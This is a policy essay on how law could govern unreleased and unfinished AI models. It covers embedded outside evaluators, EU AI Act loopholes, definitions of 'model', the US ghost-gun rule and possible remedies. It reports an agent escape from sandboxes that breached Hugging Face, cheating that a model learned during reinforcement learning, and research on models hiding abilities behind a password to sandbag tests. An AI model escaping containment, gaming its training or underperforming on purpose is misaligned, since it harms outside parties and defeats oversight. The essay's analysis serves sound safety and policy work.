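If the new guidelines had applied to IM1, the central claim of its safety case would have been that agents couldn't reach anything outside their sandboxes. A good dissenting report might have pointed out that many sandboxes shared a service with its own internet connection. In late May a team saw an agent online, which showed that the claim was false. Under the guidelines, this would have triggered a plan to pause every affected run, but that would have worked only if the observation had reached the people responsible for the safety case. In July similar information didn't reach the people handling the outage.

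The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Read narrowly, they would have applied to IM1's training but not to the July test, although some measures, such as keeping tamper-proof records, also cover evaluations and internal use.

By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Everyone with the power to stop a training run therefore belongs to the organisation that wants to train the model.

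### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised in September to bring in independent evaluators with the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Anthropic has so far gone further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Other evaluators get less than METR does. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

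OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, which a review before release can miss. Apollo's team of six has access to selected unreleased models and checkpoints for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

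That restriction looks more serious now that OpenAI has fired three safety researchers, in the autumn, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them told reporters they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the men says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties, and an evaluator learns much less if employees won't talk. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that in an earlier pilot with METR and Redwood, OpenAI also redacted some of the findings METR could share.

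The voluntary White House Accord of 29 September contains a weaker version of the same promise. It also covers unreleased models because the six companies agreed to monitor training as well as deployment. It encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", in the words CNBC quotes, but each company chooses its own. OpenAI presents its November agreements as meeting this commitment.

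Evaluators' financial ties to AI developers are another problem. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued against such ties.

### The cost to research and the difficulty of checking

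Rules on training and internal work burden research that may never harm anyone. OpenAI's experience supports this objection. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security caused significant costs and delays, and that many research tasks were still on hold in August. Monitoring increases the computing an activity uses by an estimated 20 per cent. Some of the delayed work was safety research, which OpenAI had to move to secure systems first.

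The best argument for regulating models before release is that outsiders otherwise bear the harm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Transformer, compares the July intrusion to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. Aircraft makers can't claim that test flights are private research. A rule could still exempt most academic work, including projects like Pythia, by covering only very capable models that act through tools.

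Some evidence suggests that the spending works. OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was a fairly easy test because OpenAI designed the system knowing what had happened. The quick response in September is better evidence because nobody had planned that incident, though the model still escaped.

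Verification is the harder part of the objection. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself accepts that fully investigating one incident, including finding which training runs caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

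Investigators can check what happened in one run without auditing the whole company. With good records, three people learned a lot about the July incident in six days. It would be sensible for a law to require the tamper-proof logs that OpenAI proposes, which would make this easier. Investigators would still need to know that an incident had happened. The public heard about the July incident because Hugging Face noticed an intruder, and a company could keep quiet about an escape that no victim had detected.

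On 1 December InfoCom reported a further proposal from Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Companies would agree on capability thresholds and prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed a threshold. Common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind their rivals, as OpenAI says it did during its own pause. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the standards.

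The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A developer can measure it at any checkpoint, even before the model can follow instructions, which makes it useful for unfinished models. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. It probably also wouldn't have revealed the cheating that IM1 picked up in reinforcement learning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

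## Finding and closing gaps: two studies and a firearms precedent

The July intrusion revealed gaps in the rules on unreleased models only after it had harmed another company. Researchers can also look for gaps in advance by reading a law as a company trying to avoid its duties would. Three researchers did this for the EU AI Act in 2025, and another group tried to repair the definitions that such laws depend on. American firearms law offers a third approach, a rule written specifically for unfinished products.

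### Reading the AI Act as an opponent would

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the word "avoision" for conduct on the border between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion. They looked for ways a firm could escape duties under the Act while keeping the benefits of its business. They listed only tactics that complied with the letter of the Act, worked against its purpose, and made the firm better off than ordinary compliance would. The third condition isn't hard to meet, because compliance can cost up to €400,000 and add as much as 17 per cent to development costs, according to estimates they cite.

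Their tactics fall into three groups:

- **Staying out of scope.** A company could run its model outside the EU and have a person there turn the output into a decision about someone in the EU. The company would then argue that nobody had used the AI's output in the EU.
- **Using an exemption.** It could present commercial work as research, or publish weights that hardly anyone can afford to run and claim the benefits of being open.
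- **Getting into a lighter category.** It could distil a model to below the compute threshold, or choose benchmarks on which the model looks weak.

Yew and colleagues support these with precedents from other industries. For example, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to produce similar plants that didn't legally count as genetically modified.

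The example closest to base models concerns companies that use a high-risk AI system built by someone else. Under the Act, a company that substantially modifies such a system takes on the provider's duties. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company might therefore choose "prompt-tuning" over fine-tuning. By prompt-tuning they mean steering the model with written instructions and a few examples. Suppose a recruitment firm wants its CV-sorting system to give more weight to apprenticeships. It could fine-tune the model on thousands of past decisions or describe the preference in the prompt. The effect on applicants might be the same, but the firm could more easily argue that the prompt wasn't a substantial modification.

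This tactic matters less for the Act's separate rules on models. The Commission's one-third rule already exempts most companies that fine-tune, so they have little to gain by switching to prompts.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little documentation of firms doing any of this, partly because the Act was so new. Their reading can show that the text leaves a route open and that someone could profit from it, but not how many firms take it or whether a court would let them. Some of their precedents failed in court. American defendants lost when they claimed that their commercial work was "experimental use" of a patent, and a judge refused to dismiss a biometric privacy case against Google, which had argued that the relevant conduct took place on remote servers.

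Even evidence of the behaviour would be hard to interpret. Writing a prompt is cheaper and quicker than fine-tuning, so many firms would choose it if the Act didn't exist.

Still, this kind of reading takes few resources, and regulators can act on it without waiting for a scandal. The Commission's guidelines came out a month after the conference where the paper appeared, and they narrowed two of the routes the paper describes. They set strict conditions for open licences and count the compute used to generate private training data for a distilled model. Yew and colleagues also recommend risk assessments by independent outsiders and technical standards for counting compute when training is spread across many devices.

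### Where a model ends and a system begins

Some of these tactics work because the law's basic terms are unclear. To collect the definitions counted at the start, Sun and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 in which a word like "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They kept 37 of the 896 papers they found. They also went through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand.

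Most of the official definitions come from a standard AI textbook and a 2019 report by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That report defined a model as a representation of a system's surroundings. By 2024 the OECD also used the word for almost anything that turns inputs into outputs. The OECD said its definition of a system deliberately didn't address liability, but EU lawmakers then based legal duties on a very similar definition.

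The distinction can determine who gets punished. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the components they had added, not the underlying model.

Sun and colleagues propose counting an item as part of the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. They also include the architecture, which isn't trained, because the parameters can't produce anything without it.

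| Item | Part of the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | They are trained parameters |
| Adapter file | Yes | It is trained, and doesn't work without the base model |
| Written system prompt | No | It is text that the model receives |
| Database the model searches | No | It holds data, not trained parameters |
| Filter with a fixed list of banned words | No | It has no trained parameters |
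| Filter produced by training | Sometimes | It has trained parameters of its own |
| Chat interface | No | It connects the model to its users |

Sun and colleagues' test is weakest on trained filters. It counts them as part of the model in some cases, but the paper later describes output filters as system components. Another of its rules probably resolves this by treating trained parts as one model when they work together on a single output and can't do that job separately. Under that rule, a filter that can check any text by itself would be a second model inside the same system.

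The test also gives an odd result for prompts. Engineers often use "prompt tuning" to mean training a short string of numbers that the software adds to every input, which is different from what Yew and colleagues describe. Those numbers are trained parameters, so they would probably be part of the model, while a written prompt with the same effect would not.

Base models and checkpoints both pass the test, so a law that adopted this definition couldn't leave them out by accident. But a Pythia checkpoint saved after a single training step passes as easily as the finished model, because the definition classifies a file by type and doesn't consider how close it is to being useful. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled when a modification creates a new model. If a technical term is too narrow for a law's purpose, they advise lawmakers to extend the law with an explicit provision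 rather than redefine the term.

### The American rule on unfinished guns

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires companies that make or sell firearms to get a federal licence, check buyers' backgrounds, keep sales records and put serial numbers on their products. Its definition of a firearm covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. It also covers the frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, even when a company sells it separately.

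More recently, companies began selling kits and nearly finished frames for people to complete at home. Some sellers argued that these weren't firearms, so selling them required no licence or background checks. Police call the finished weapons "ghost guns" because they are hard to trace. Law-enforcement agencies asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of them in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

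The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives responded with *Definition of “Frame or Receiver” and Identification of Firearms* (2022). The rule covers parts kits and partly complete frames or receivers if their maker designed them to be completed, or if someone can "readily" complete them. It excludes a raw casting or block of material until the item is clearly identifiable as an unfinished part of a weapon.

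Under the proposed definition printed in Small Arms Review, "readily" describes a process that is fairly efficient, quick and easy, but not necessarily the quickest or easiest. ATF weighs eight factors, none of which is decisive alone. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) lists them as time, ease, expertise, equipment, expense, availability of parts, scope and feasibility.

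Manufacturers and gun owners sued before the rule took effect. They argued that the 1968 act never covers kits or unfinished frames, however little work remains. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 7–2 in March 2025.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, first considered whether a kit can be a "weapon". He reasoned that people often use the name of a manufactured object for an unfinished one if its purpose is clear, as with a disassembled rifle. The act also counts starter guns as weapons, though they need work before they can fire a bullet, so Congress can't have meant only working weapons.

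He then noted that buyers could assemble a "Buy Build Shoot" kit from the company Polymer80 in about 20 minutes with common tools. This took no more time, skill or special equipment than converting a starter gun, so the kit qualified. He also noted that ATF had regulated some unfinished frames and receivers for decades and that the challengers did not object to that practice.

Because the challengers attacked the whole rule, the government had to show only that the act covers some unfinished products. The Court didn't decide how incomplete a kit must be to fall outside the act. Justice Clarence Thomas, in a dissent quoted by Reason (2025), objected that the words "frame" and "receiver" don't cover unfinished parts and that the majority was rewriting the statute.

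The rule remains in force for most people. In 2026 the Trump administration decided to keep the rule's definition of frames and receivers, according to a Justice Department email quoted in The Western Journal's *Trump DOJ Keeps Biden-Era Gun Rule*. But on 17 August a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, held the rule unconstitutional on grounds the Supreme Court hadn't considered. The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026) reports that he found the rule too vague and in violation of the Second Amendment right to bear arms. He blocked enforcement only against the company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, and only for some of the company's products. The government could still appeal.

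The vagueness finding is more relevant to AI. O'Connor wrote that the rule left it to ATF's "subjective determination" when a "hunk of metal or plastic" is covered (quoted in Clements, 2026, *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era ‘ghost gun’ restrictions*). ATF had argued that "readily" was an old term in firearms law, and that courts had repeatedly rejected vagueness challenges to it in the definition of a machine gun.

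### Could someone readily complete a model?

Neither the rule nor these rulings mention AI, so applying the factors to models is only an illustration. The table applies them to Heron, assuming 512 chips at $2 an hour, working as efficiently as Olmo 3's. The base model can be finished by post-training or by distillation. Post-training in DeepSeek's proportions takes 5 per cent of the original compute. Distillation with three passes through a set of examples as large as DeepSeek's takes about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

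| Factor | Heron's base model | Heron's checkpoint after 10% of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 45 days, or 14 hours by distillation | More than two years to finish pre-training |
| Ease | Published methods exist, but reinforcement learning can go wrong | Harder, because a long pre-training run comes first |
| Expertise | A team that can train models on hundreds of chips | The same, plus experience of pre-training |
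| Equipment | Rented data-centre chips | The same chips for far longer |
| Availability of other parts | Problems with checkable answers, or a strong model's answers | These, plus 18 trillion tokens of text |
| Expense | $1.1 million, or about $14,000 by distillation | $20 million before any post-training |
| Scope (how much has to change) | A small addition to the training | Nine times the training done so far |
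| Feasibility (whether the work could ruin the item) | A failed attempt leaves the original file intact | The same |

No hobbyist could finish Heron's base model with common tools in 20 minutes, but a company could do it within days or weeks, and many start-ups could afford the distillation. By these factors, the base model seems readily completable for a business, if not for most individuals. The early checkpoint is more like a raw casting, though a checkpoint from 95 per cent of the way through training would be close to the base model.

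The gap between $14,000 and $1.1 million shows how much depends on what "complete" means. A gun is complete when it can fire, but a model has no clear point of completion. Distillation might produce a decent maths assistant that still falls well short of what reinforcement learning could get from the same weights. Someone could also stop ordinary pre-training at the 10 per cent checkpoint, briefly train the model on selected data and have a poor but working chatbot. A rule on models would therefore have to specify what a model must be able to do to count as complete.

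ATF's exclusion for raw material doesn't transfer well to models either. A casting may not yet be recognisable as a gun part, but a model file has its full architecture from the first step. Even the Pythia checkpoints from before training, whose weights are random, are clearly unfinished language models. A rule on models would have to set the lower limit by compute or ability rather than appearance.

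### Where the comparison fails

A gun kit makes one gun, and each buyer has to do the work of finishing it, so it makes sense to judge a kit by how hard that work is for an ordinary buyer with ordinary tools. An AI model only has to be finished once, because a skilled team can then share the result with everyone at almost no cost. It should therefore be judged by how hard the work is for the most capable person likely to try, which makes expertise and expense much weaker reasons to exempt a file. Serial numbers and background checks also work on individual sales, and there is no equivalent for a model that anyone can copy.

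The work needed to finish a kit stays about the same after the company sells it, but the work needed to finish a model can fall within weeks, as it did for V3-Base when DeepSeek explained how it had trained R1. Under a "readily completed" test, a file could go from exempt to covered without its publisher doing anything, and the publisher couldn't recall it. It would be fairer to judge a file by the methods known at its release, with some allowance for progress, but nobody knows how large that allowance should be.

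Gorsuch's argument about names also depended on an unfinished weapon having a clear purpose. A base model already has many lawful uses. Researchers study how it learned, and companies adapt it to tasks such as sorting documents, so publishing one is poor evidence that the developer expects anybody to build something dangerous.

The biggest difference is in the law on the finished product. The 2022 rule extended duties that already applied to every commercial gun. If DeepSeek has only light duties for R1 in the EU, treating V3-Base as a nearly finished R1 adds very little. Lawmakers have to decide what duties apply to finished models before it is worth arguing about unfinished ones.

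### Five remedies and what they cost

The firearms test is one of several ways to write a rule that covers components. The table applies four of these ways to cases that existing rules handle badly, using a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for any rule that needs one.

| Remedy | Another firm finishes Heron's base model | Another firm trains Heron's 70% checkpoint briefly on selected data | Someone publishes an adapter that removes Heron's refusals | Someone distils Heron into a small model |
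|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count compute cumulatively | Covered | Not covered, since the total stays below 10²⁵ | Covered | Not covered, unless Heron's own training counts |
| Name derivatives | Covered | Covered only if the checkpoint or the planned run is | Covered | Covered only if the definition includes distillation |
| Test ease of completion | Base model covered at release | Checkpoint probably covered at release | Covered only if the test includes removing refusals | Not covered |
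| Use a capability trigger | Covered if capable enough | Covered if capable enough | Covered if capable enough | Covered if capable enough |

Cumulative counting prevents companies from dividing a large run between them. Its main drawback is that anyone who changes a large model becomes responsible for the model's entire compute total. Someone who spent an afternoon making a small Heron adapter would be responsible for a model of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's one-third rule avoids this, but it again leaves small, dangerous changes uncovered. Cumulative counting also requires honest figures from every earlier developer.

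A law that names derivatives removes doubt about whether it covers adapters, merged models and fine-tuned copies. But there are so many derivatives that if each author has duties, most of the paperwork will concern harmless models. Making the original developer answer for all of them, as SB 1047 largely intended, may lead the developer not to publish the model.

A test of how easily others could complete a model is the only one of the five remedies aimed directly at unfinished files. Its main drawback is uncertainty. O'Connor's complaint about vagueness would be stronger here, since a kit maker can at least time someone assembling the kit. A regulator could make the test clearer by fixing a budget, a set of example answers and a list of training methods. A $100,000 budget would cover the distillation route for Heron but not the longer one, though a large developer could afford both. Developers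 would then know whether the test covered their files, but it would go out of date whenever someone found a better training method.

Capability triggers look best in the table because they apply regardless of how a model was made, but they are also the easiest to game. Yew and colleagues describe research in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic performed at a chosen level on a benchmark when the prompt contained a password, so a developer could in principle hide an ability from a regulator. They compare this to Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests. Independent testing would help, but it takes time and gives outsiders access to valuable files. Testers would also have to do some post-training on a base model first.

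Scheduled review gives officials a regular chance to fix the other four, though it doesn't cover any of these cases by itself. It is also slow. California's yearly review can only recommend changes to the legislature, while V3-Base became R1 in a month. Sun and colleagues recommend leaving details to guidance or technical standards, which officials can update without a new law. This is faster, but it gives officials more power and developers less warning.

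Lawmakers could reduce some of these drawbacks by combining the remedies. A rule could use planned and inherited compute to select the largest models, then require their developers to do a fixed amount of hostile fine-tuning and post-training before publishing any weights. Companies that later modified a model would have duties only if their versions had abilities clearly beyond those the developer had found and reported. That would spare most people who fine-tune for ordinary purposes. But a company that finished someone else's model would still have to test it to learn whether it had any duties, and an anonymous uploader probably wouldn't run the tests.
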